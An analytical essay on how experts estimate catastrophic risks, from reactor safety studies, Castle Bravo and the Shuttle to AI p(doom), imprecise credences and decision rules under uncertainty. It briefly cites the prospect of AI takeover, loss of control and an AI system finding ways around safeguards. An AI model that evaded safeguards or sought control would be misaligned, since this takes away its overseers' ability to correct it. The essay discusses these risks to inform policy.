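The Commission then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, though it was confident that the margins of error were much too narrow. The data were sparse, and the analysts had no good way to quantify failures with a common cause, such as the loss of an electrical supply that two pumps depend on. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's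 summary. Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents in that time in which a core melted: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's estimate but within its upper bound. If the estimate had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. The estimate was therefore probably too low, but three accidents are too few to show by how much.

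The answer also depends on what is counted. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five, or one in 3,000 reactor-years. Adding earlier partial melts, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would raise the rate further. Benjamin and colleagues also note that the first two of their accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the estimate. But that period ends just after an accident, which makes the rate look higher than it was. Someone defending the study could reply that the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design quite unlike the two reactors that Rasmussen's team analysed.

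Benjamin and colleagues go further in the study's defence, arguing that only Fukushima came from a risk the study had covered. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments left the operators unable to tell what was happening, and at Chernobyl the operators took actions that no existing analysis had considered. If only Fukushima counts, the rate is one in 15,000, close to the estimate. This suggests that Rasmussen's team was roughly right about the failures it listed, and that most of the error came from failures it missed. But one accident is weak evidence for that, and people who live near a reactor need to know the risk from both kinds of failure.

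### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, while physicists were planning the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against ignition in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared how fast burning nitrogen would release energy with how fast the hot air would lose it as radiation. Even when they assumed very high reaction rates, the air lost energy faster than the burning released it, so any burning would die out. They gave no probability. They wrote that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory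 experimental basis, and recommended further work.

The often-quoted three-in-a-million chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders. In her account, this was about the highest chance Compton would accept without stopping the project, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. No known calculation from the project gives such a probability. Hans Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition had never been a matter of probability because it was impossible.

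The physicists were right that the air would not ignite, and countries have since set off more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. But this doesn't show that "three in a million" was accurate, since almost any low probability would have fitted the outcome. As with the particle colliders, the uncertainty was mostly about whether the physicists' argument was sound, and the 1946 report contains no estimate of how likely that was.

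### Castle Bravo

Bomb designers made a much worse prediction for Castle Bravo, a 1954 test at Bikini Atoll. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which they knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 too, and each split produced more tritium and released another neutron. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died months later.

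The designers' range of 4 to 8 megatons did not allow for this, because they had calculated the range with the same model. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord remarks that physicists on the bomb programme made two major calculations about thermonuclear reactions, and got this one wrong and the one about igniting the atmosphere right. He thinks this record was not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on, though he doesn't conclude that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 50%.

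### Which way the errors ran

The largest errors came from dangers that analysts left out or did not take seriously. The designers of Castle Bravo left out a nuclear reaction, and Rasmussen's team left out the possibility that instruments would mislead operators. For the Shuttle, a longer list of dangers would not have helped, because NASA already knew that seals could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could hit the spacecraft, which later doomed Columbia. Benjamin and colleagues say these risks were underappreciated, and blame overconfidence after earlier successes.

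Dependent failures made some of the errors worse. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators that were meant to cover for one another. Predictions can also be wrong together, as they were in the Castle series. The next test, Romeo, used the same kind of fuel and yielded 11 megatons when its designers had originally expected 4. Institutional pressure distorted estimates most at NASA. Feynman found that the managers' figure for main engine failure was also 1 in 100,000, while engineers who reported to them estimated 1 in 300.

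Most of these estimates were too low, but that may partly reflect which cases people remember. When an engineer overestimates a danger and nothing happens, nobody investigates why. The less famous cases are more mixed. Koon, another test in the Castle series, yielded about a tenth of the megaton its designers predicted. Weatherwax's figure for the Shuttle was higher than the eventual loss rate, and Teller's fear about the atmosphere was groundless.

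Rockets provide a fairer sample because they were not chosen for their disasters. For 19 launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1999, Benjamin and colleagues found that about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that analysts usually model a mature vehicle, after testing and early flights have removed many of its faults, so new rockets fail more often than predicted. This is a reason to expect estimates for new technologies to be too low, but the evidence is somewhat indirect because nobody had carried out a risk assessment for most of the 19 systems.

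Benjamin and colleagues suggest correcting for the bias. They would roughly double the calculated risk for a system that resembles earlier ones and whose builders are in no hurry, and multiply it by up to ten for a system that uses very new technology and is built under extreme time pressure. Advanced AI fits the second description quite well. But the researchers took most of their data from spaceflight, and a multiplier makes sense only for small probabilities, since multiplying 20% by ten gives 200%.

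### Downer and Apostolakis

John Downer, who studies how experts assess technological risk, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that nobody can know in advance that a complex new technology is extremely reliable. To show by testing that an airliner will suffer a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to fly it for billions of hours. If they rely on shorter tests or calculations, they have to judge which differences from real flight matter, and some of those judgements will be wrong in ways that no reasonable engineer could have foreseen. Downer accepts that airliners are extremely reliable. He thinks we know this because airlines have flown similar designs millions of times, and because manufacturers change the designs slowly and learn from each crash. He thinks nuclear reactors are too few and too varied for us to establish their reliability in the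 same way.

Downer has also described how experts defend risk assessment after an accident. They say the assessment didn't apply to that kind of plant, the operators broke the rules, or engineers have since fixed the problem. Removing Three Mile Island and Chernobyl from the nuclear record looks like such a defence. If analysts may set aside every accident they failed to include, no accident can show that their estimates were wrong.

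The engineer George Apostolakis, who later became a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defended quantitative risk assessment in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He says that decisions should never depend on its overall risk estimates alone, and admits that the method deals poorly with software, safety culture and human decisions during an accident. He thinks its main value is that analysts have to examine thousands of possible sequences of failures, and so find weaknesses they would otherwise miss.

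According to Apostolakis, engineers before the 1975 Reactor Safety Study worried mainly about the largest pipes breaking, and believed that a core would melt about once in 100 million years. The study found that small leaks and human mistakes mattered more, and that the risk was about 5,000 times higher than that. The Three Mile Island accident later began with a valve that stuck open and leaked, and the operators made it worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water. A regulator who had taken the study seriously would have been better prepared for the accident, even though its estimate of the total risk was probably too low.

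These two positions are largely compatible. Downer is right that the totals can't establish extreme safety, but the analysis can still be useful, as Apostolakis argues. For AI, Downer's argument counts mainly against very low estimates. Developers change AI systems far faster than manufacturers change airliners, so nobody has the track record needed to justify putting the risk at one in a billion. The argument is a much weaker objection to an estimate of 10%, which doesn't depend on knowing that AI is extremely reliable.

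### Risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why risk calculations based on the failure rates of pumps and valves don't transfer to AI. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and developers keep changing it. Unlike a pump, an AI system may also find a way around a safeguard.

The method starts with a structured list of a system's abilities, its specialised knowledge, its means of acting (such as internet access) and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors take each item in turn, suppose it reaches the highest level plausible for that system while the others stay the same, and work out what harm could follow. They trace the steps forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, much as in event trees and fault trees. They then give each scenario one of six levels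 of severity and a broad band of likelihood, and record their evidence and assumptions. A spreadsheet combines the results into a report card.

This would help with some of the old errors. If NASA's officials had had to write down why eroded seals were safe, someone might have challenged the "safety factor of three" sooner. Assessors also consider pairs of items, which makes them less likely to miss a danger that arises only from a combination. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and take the highest reasonable estimate, which counters optimism like that of NASA's managers. But taking the highest estimate could overcorrect. If a scenario has five steps and assessors double the probability of each, the estimated probability of the whole scenario becomes 32 times as high.

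Other errors would remain. When there is little data, giving a broad band is more honest than giving a precise number, but a manager who believed the risk was 1 in 100,000 would still have chosen the wrong band. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, but their list may still look complete to the people using it, as the diagrams did in the fault-tree experiment.

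*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what AI risk models still lack. The discussion concentrated on people using AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control. In one of the methods the paper compares, modellers estimate how often attackers will try, how likely they are to complete each step and how much damage they would do, then estimate how much AI raises each number. Because modellers can cover only some scenarios, many of the resulting totals may be lower bounds on the risk, which was also a problem in the Reactor Safety Study. A lower bound can't show a regulator that the risk is below some limit.

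Most current models also assume that the steps are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 3% of the time, but if the same skill decides all five, it succeeds 50% of the time. Modelling the dependence is hard because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten pairs for five quantities to 45 for ten. In 1978, the Lewis group made much the same complaint about failures with a common cause.

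Nobody can yet check these models against real catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of them instead, for example with trials that measure how much an AI system helps novices to hack. They also recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. This doesn't help if the models all leave out the same thing, as the predictions for Bravo and Romeo did. Some modellers have begun to use AI systems instead of human experts to estimate the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the systems making the estimates are of the same kind as the systems being assessed.

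Jackson and colleagues take institutional pressure more seriously than NASA did. They want independent evaluators because AI developers have strong commercial reasons to present their systems as safe. They also say that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Their argument for using the models is close to Apostolakis's. Two models may give very different figures for the expected damage and still rank the same safeguard as the most effective at reducing it, and a government could act on that ranking without trusting either figure.

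## Deciding with ranges instead of single probabilities

A government can sometimes choose well without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, because the same choice is best at every probability it considers plausible. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argued that very similar policies are warranted whether the chance of human extinction is 2% or 17%. If so, a government that is sure the chance lies between those figures doesn't need a more precise estimate. But many people's estimates are below 2%, and the best policy may not be the same across a range wide enough to include them.

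### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns that each contain 100 balls, all of them red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour. Nobody knows the proportions in the other. Players win $100 if they draw the colour they bet on. Many people would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and they also prefer the known urn when they bet on black.

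No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. People who prefer the known urn for both colors act as if red and black each had less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%. These people break Savage's conditions for consistent choice, and Ellsberg reported that some of them wanted to keep their preferences even after thinking it over.

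An imprecise credence is a belief represented by a set or range of probabilities instead of one number. The credence in drawing red might range from 0% to 100% for the unknown urn, but is just 50% for the known one. Someone who would pay at most £2 for the betting argument's £100 catastrophe ticket, and sell it for no less than £20, has an imprecise credence of 2% to 20%.

People with imprecise credences learn by updating every probability in the set. Suppose someone's range for AI catastrophe is 0.1% to 25%, and they observe something ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. Their new range is about 1% to 77%. But if they had started with everything between 0% and 100%, they would still have that range after any amount of such evidence. To learn anything, they have to exclude some extreme values in advance, and choosing 0.1% rather than 0.2% as the lower end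 is as hard to justify as choosing a single probability. This difficulty matters less when small changes to the ends of the range would not change what they should do.

### Irving's 50%

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that AI smarter than humans kills everyone at about 50%, but says he isn't claiming precision. The figure reflects several basic disputes about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

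A few years ago, Irving settled on a range of 10% to 90% because he could not be more exact, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavred, which relays an article in the British *Express*. He later decided that the honest solution was to take the middle. He still doesn't expect his estimate to leave that range before people have either survived superintelligence or failed to.

The middle of a range doesn't show how far further research could move the estimate. Suppose a drastic measure is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is above 60%. A person who says 50% would reject it. But if they say 50% because they think further research would lead them to either 10% or 90%, they should be willing to pay for that research, since it might change their decision. By contrast, no research before the toss would change a 50% estimate for a fair coin. For a similar reason, Bates cared more about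 the spread of the results in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* than about their average.

The middle of a range also depends on whether a forecaster uses probabilities or odds. Irving's range has the same middle either way, because odds of 1 to 9 and 9 to 1 balance at even odds. But a range of 0.1% to 25% has a middle of about 12.6% if the forecaster averages the two probabilities, and 1.8%, a seventh as large, if the forecaster takes the geometric mean of the odds.

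A 50% given on its own can also mean quite different things. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training AI systems to follow instructions, gave his estimate as "something like a coin flip" in lectures in autumn 2026. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) explain in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that his figure is for an AI takeover, which need not kill everyone, and that it assumes people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he hopes they will do better. Irving's figure is for everyone's death, and he doesn't attach that condition.

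Irving may not need the 50% figure to conclude that governments should pause AI development now. If a pause is worthwhile when the risk is 10%, and it removes the same share of the risk at every level, it is also worthwhile at 50% and 90%. To reject his conclusion, someone who disputes the 50% would have to explain why the risk is below 10%, or why a pause would fail or have downsides that outweigh its benefits.

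### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes keeping the probability but also reporting how much the forecaster doesn't know. He starts with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If the person assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of a star is 1/3.

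For AI, Lohn writes a forecaster's view as three numbers that add up to 1, [C, N, I]. C is the forecaster's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is their certainty that none will, and I is their ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, its Plausibility is 1 − N, and its probability is C/(C + N).

| View | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
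| No ignorance: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Almost complete ignorance: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Two experts who hold the views in the last two rows could both say 25%. One has strong evidence, three-quarters of it against catastrophe, while the other has hardly any evidence either way and can rule out almost nothing. A minister who heard only "25%" would not know how much evidence was behind it.

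Lohn also shows that people may agree more than their probabilities suggest. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the concerned group began at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Both groups could have had a Belief in catastrophe of 0.0005, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the participants for triplets. He thinks the two groups' stated reasons point to different levels of Belief.

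The formula for probability is the weakest part of the proposal. It ignores I, so when ignorance is large, the answer depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers. If the nearly ignorant expert's C rose from 0.001 to 0.002, with N unchanged, the probability would jump from 25% to 40%. Philippe Smets, who developed this branch of mathematics, preferred to divide the ignorance equally between the possible outcomes when someone has to make a decision. That method gives the nearly ignorant expert a probability of 49.9%, so the two experts no longer agree.

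Combining experts' views causes more trouble. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32. If the experts are instead 85% and 80% certain that no catastrophe will happen, the two standard rules for combining their views give 0.03 and 0.042. The result can therefore change about tenfold depending on how the analyst interprets the remaining percentages. Lohn calls the variety of rules, and the strange results they sometimes give, an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable.

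His practical advice doesn't depend on any of the rules. He wants policymakers who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert who had to answer both questions could not present near-total ignorance as a considered estimate of 25%.

### A worked decision

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a government can take a precaution that costs 1. The precaution cuts the probability of catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 10% to 9%. If the probability without the precaution is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of 1,000p, and taking the precaution has an expected cost of 1 + 900p. The precaution reduces the expected cost of catastrophe by 100p and itself costs 1, so it is worth taking if p is above 1%.

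If the government's range is 2% to 25%, the precaution saves between 2 and 25 units, so the government should take it even if experts disagree about the exact probability. If the range is 0.1% to 25%, the precaution could save as little as 0.1 units or as much as 25. Some probabilities in that range would justify the precaution and others wouldn't, so the government needs a rule for choosing. Decision theorists have proposed several.

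One rule is to choose the action with the best worst-case expected value. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it a mathematical foundation in 1989, partly to explain choices like those in Ellsberg's example. Here the worst case is a probability of 25%, where doing nothing costs 250 and the precaution costs 226, so the government takes the precaution.

Minimax regret instead compares each action with the action that would have been best. If the government does nothing and the probability is 25%, it loses 24 more than necessary. If it takes the precaution and the probability is 0.1%, it loses 0.9 more than necessary. The rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is again the precaution.

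The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, called E-admissibility, permits any action that is best at some probability in the range. Doing nothing is best at 0.1% and the precaution is best at 25%, so the government may do either. Levi allowed further criteria for choosing between permitted actions, but the range itself provides none.

Real precautions can backfire. A limit on AI development in one country might move the work to another with weaker rules. Suppose the government thinks the precaution could have any effect from cutting the risk by a tenth to raising it by a twentieth.

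| Rule | Precaution certainly cuts the risk by a tenth | Precaution might raise the risk by up to a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected value | Take it (226 against 250) | Do nothing (250 against 263.5) |
| Minimax regret | Take it (0.9 against 24) | Take it (13.5 against 24) |
| E-admissibility | Either | Either |

Worst-case reasoning now rules out the precaution, because the worst-case loss with it is 1 + 250 × 1.05 = 263.5, compared with 250 without it. Only the worst possibility for each action counts, so the precaution would be ruled out even if it were very likely to help. To pass this test, a precaution here must be guaranteed to remove at least 1/250 of the risk. The same reasoning can rule out almost every precaution whose effects are uncertain, even though people often appeal to the worst case when they argue for precautions against AI.

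The precaution is still the better choice under minimax regret, because failing to take one that works (a regret of 24) is worse than taking one that backfires (13.5). The choice would change only if the precaution could raise the risk by more than about 9%.

Minimax regret has its own faults. In the original decision, the regrets depend on how far the range extends on either side of the 1% threshold. It extends 24 points above and only 0.9 below, so the rule favours the precaution. This is equivalent to checking whether the middle of the range is above 1%. In any choice between two actions that depends on one probability in this way, minimax regret gives the same answer as Irving's method of taking the middle. But the upper end of the range then has the most influence on the decision. If almost all of a government's experts say 0.1% but it can't exclude a single estimate of 2%, it will take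 the precaution.

Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the result. Suppose the government can adopt either the original precaution or a second one at the same price, but not both. The second raises the risk by a twentieth if the original would cut it by a tenth, and cuts it by a tenth if the original would raise it by a twentieth. The largest possible regret is now 37.5 for each precaution and still 24 for doing nothing. So the government should do nothing, although it should have adopted the original precaution when that was the only one available.

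The level of risk matters less for measures that lower it by a fixed amount. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is about a thousandth of the world's population, so he must mean 0.1 percentage points. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 25% to 24.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of the existing risk, they would save about 8,000 lives in expectation at a risk of 0.1% and two million at 25%. In both cases, someone has to estimate how much mathematicians can reduce the risk, which may be as hard as estimating the risk itself.

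### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) objects that people with imprecise credences can make foolish sequences of choices. Suppose someone's credence in a claim runs from 10% to 90%. A bookmaker offers them a bet that wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Immediately afterwards, the bookmaker offers a second bet that wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5.

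Yet each bet looks bad at one end of the range. The bet against the claim has an expected loss of $7.50 if the probability is 90%, and the bet on the claim has the same expected loss if it is 10%. E-admissibility therefore permits the person to refuse each bet, and worst-case reasoning requires it. A person who refuses both gives up a certain $5, even if they knew from the start that both offers were coming. A person with a single credence p can't justify refusing both. They value the bets at 15 − 25p and 25p − 10 dollars, which add up to $5, so at least one must be worth taking.

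Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that people should choose a single plan for both bets. Taking both beats refusing both at every probability in the range, so refusing both is never a sensible plan. Elga answers that someone who has refused one bet would then have to accept the other because of that refusal, even though the refusal no longer affects what they could win or lose. Whether this is a problem depends on whether people can have a reason to carry out a plan after the choices that led to it are over. Many people think they can have such a reason, for example when they keep a promise to themselves.

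Jake Chandler replied in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (2014) that Elga had not justified such a strong requirement, and that at least one way of choosing with imprecise credences satisfies a slightly weaker one. Minimax regret avoids the trap in this example. Refusing either bet risks a regret of $12.50 and accepting it risks only $7.50, so the person takes both. But they do this because the rule treats their range as equivalent to its midpoint, 50%. Elga could fairly say that such a person has a sharp credence in practice.

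The objection therefore applies mainly to rules that let people refuse anything that looks bad at some probability in the range. A government that followed such a rule might reject a safety measure because the risk could be low, then reject a profitable use of AI because the risk could be high, and end up worse off than if it had accepted both.

### Cluelessness

The worked decision counted only the cost of the precaution and its effect on the risk. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) considers what happens when people try to count all the consequences of an action. Leaving home a minute late may change who meets whom, and eventually who is born. We have no reason to expect those changes to be better or worse than the effects of leaving on time, so it seems reasonable to ignore them. Greaves thinks other cases are harder, because people have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh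 them. A treaty to slow AI down would give researchers more time to make it safe. It might also delay medical cures, or grant governments surveillance powers that they never give up.

Andreas Mogensen combined this problem with imprecise credences in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He used a rule called maximality, which rules out an action only if some other action is better under every probability in the set. He argued that people who give full weight to indirect effects can't show that they should donate to a charity that prevents malaria rather than one that grants wishes to sick children.

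The same reasoning can leave even the easy version of the worked decision unresolved. Suppose the precaution might change the rest of history, for better or worse, by up to 10,000 units. Then the government can't say that it should take the precaution, even if the chance of catastrophe is certainly between 2% and 25%, because the possible side effects are much larger than the 2 to 25 units the precaution saves. Minimax regret would still recommend the precaution, but only because the possible side effects are equally large in both directions. If they could be 10,100 units for the worse and only 10,000 for the better, the recommendation would change, and nobody can estimate them that closely.

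Critics of p(doom) who argue from cluelessness can't apply the argument only to precautions, since building AI quickly would also have vast and unknown effects on the rest of history. If the argument works, it permits a ban on AI as readily as it permits doing nothing. A government could avoid the problem by giving priority to people alive now and to effects it can foresee. It would then have to count extinction mainly as eight billion deaths, and could not appeal to the future people who would never be born.

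### Cowen's radical uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that deep uncertainty is compatible with going ahead with AI. Nobody had much idea at the start what printing or fossil fuels would lead to, he says, and nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also warns that destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together, so people who argue about AI for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism.

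Cowen then argues that "ongoing stasis" isn't an available alternative, because the stability Americans have enjoyed for decades is ending whatever they do. He also thinks AI offers huge benefits and might extend American leadership, and he sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation to slow it. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

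Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy he describes is inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people would have no idea what it would do, but they would not conclude that it was safe.

Alexander considers three ways to repair the inference. Cowen might mean that hardly anything threatens to kill everyone, so the base rate is very low. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships or superhuman AI, and the available reference classes give different rates. Cowen might instead mean that extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has about a 1% chance. But the outcomes need not be equally likely, and someone could make the chance of extinction as small as they liked by adding harmless outcomes to the list. Or Cowen might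 think that people should assume a danger is absent until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this with doctors early in the Covid-19 pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

These are good replies, and the second is especially strong because extinction includes every way AI could kill everyone, just as "the aliens kill us" includes every weapon they might have. Each specific scenario could be very unlikely without extinction itself being very unlikely.

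Alexander goes too far in the other direction when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it 50%. Suppose someone knows nothing about a future with superhuman AI and considers three claims: that everyone dies, that people survive but lose control, and that they keep control. Giving each claim 50% makes a total of 150%. To give 50% to extinction alone, they must treat "extinction" and "everything else" as equally likely, and Alexander has just explained why nobody should count outcomes this way. He says he reached his own estimate of 33% after thinking about the question a lot, so it isn't based on total uncertainty.

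Cowen's argument is more persuasive as a claim about what governments should do than about how likely extinction is. EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises his view that people worried about AI have yet to make a convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state to lower an uncertain risk. On this reading, people can't foresee the effects of restricting AI any better than the effects of AI itself, so there is no safe default. The worked decision supports part of this, since worst-case reasoning no longer favoured the precaution once the precaution could backfire.

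But this version doesn't show that anyone should go ahead with AI. Even if standing still isn't an option, some speeds may be wiser than others, and governments can still choose between building the most capable systems sooner or later. Cowen also expects that the good from AI "will considerably outweigh the bad", which is the kind of long-run forecast that he says nobody can make. He supports it with the examples of fire and the printing press, but people already know that they survived those technologies.

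### Policies that help at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development but don't go as far as Cowen. They propose that governments choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they give restrictions on releasing open models, which anyone can download and run, as an example of a policy whose burden is heavy and falls unevenly. The people and companies who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative danger.

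Some measures clearly meet their standard. In an interview with Reed (2026), Irving described three levels of action governments could take. The first is defences against biological attacks, cyberattacks and perhaps persuasion by AI, which any government can work on alone. The second is a temporary pause when developers are close to training a very dangerous model, and the third is a longer slowdown agreed by treaty. Irving wants governments to attempt all three. Defences would be useful against ordinary diseases and criminals even if AI posed no risk of extinction, but pauses and treaties would have mostly downsides in that case.

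Suppose a defensive programme costs 1 unit, prevents 1.5 units of ordinary damage, and also cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe, p, by 1% of its value. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage, the programme's expected net gain is 0.5 + 10p, which is positive at every probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal works in this case, because the government should adopt the programme without waiting for an estimate of p.

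The government still has to decide whether to take the precaution that costs 1 unit and cuts the risk by a tenth. With the defensive programme in place, the precaution saves 99p instead of 100p in expectation, so it is worth its cost if p is above 1.01% instead of 1%. The programme helps at any level of risk, but adopting it hardly changes the decision about the precaution. If the government considers only policies that help at any level of risk, it will skip the precaution, and if p is 25% it will lose almost 24 units in expectation.

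Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that restricting AI would backfire. In the original essay, they call restrictions unnecessary and expect them to increase existential risk. But no government has tried to restrict superhuman AI, so this is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation. If nobody can say whether the risk is 0.1% or 25%, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. They could correctly reply that people can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing the level of the risk. But supporters of restrictions can say the same, so both sides need specific reasons for the direction they predict.

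The cost of a precaution is also uncertain, but it may be easier to study than p(doom). Irving told Reed that he is fairly unconcerned about the economic effects of stopping all new training, because companies have barely learned to use existing models. He thinks they could keep getting better at it for ten years. He admits that stronger models would do more, and his confidence about growth rests partly on his own experience with the models and on what he has read. But if he is right, and the precaution in the worked decision cost a tenth of a unit instead of one unit, it would be worth taking at any probability above 0.1%. A range of 0.1% to 25% would then settle the decision, provided the precaution didn't backfire.

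## Words instead of numbers

A government that can choose a policy without a precise probability still has to tell the public how serious it thinks the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor think it should do this in words. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call for an end to "the charade of quantification," arguing that experts turn vague fears into numbers that look precise, and that policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears.

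### Khan's 15%

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called her views on AI techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimist. They think few people have the training to use very small or very large probabilities in decisions, and that most sort them into rough categories such as "insignificantly small". They also suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment to the cause.

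Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the form of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which gives no probability. The Center for AI Safety published it, and Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it. The one-sentence statement calls on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "admirably blunt", though they strongly disagree with it.

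Khan's remark can also support the opposite conclusion. If she had said only that she was optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor might have assumed that she agreed with them. They found a thousandfold disagreement because she gave a number, and they needed a number of their own to measure it. When they write that good policies should help even if the risk is "negligible", readers can't tell whether they mean one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

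The Statement can hide disagreements in the same way. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 50%. That probably made it easier to collect signatures, and the Statement is enough to show governments that the subject deserves attention, but a minister couldn't use it to work out how much to spend.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, what the phrase meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their estimates ranged from 20% to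 80%.

Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed giving each phrase a fixed range of probabilities. Other organisations have since done the same, but with different ranges. The table applies three of these scales to probabilities that people have given for AI catastrophe. The climate panel's ranges overlap, so the table shows the narrowest term that fits each probability.

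| Probability | Kent (1964) | IPCC | US intelligence agencies since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No term | Exceptionally unlikely | No term |
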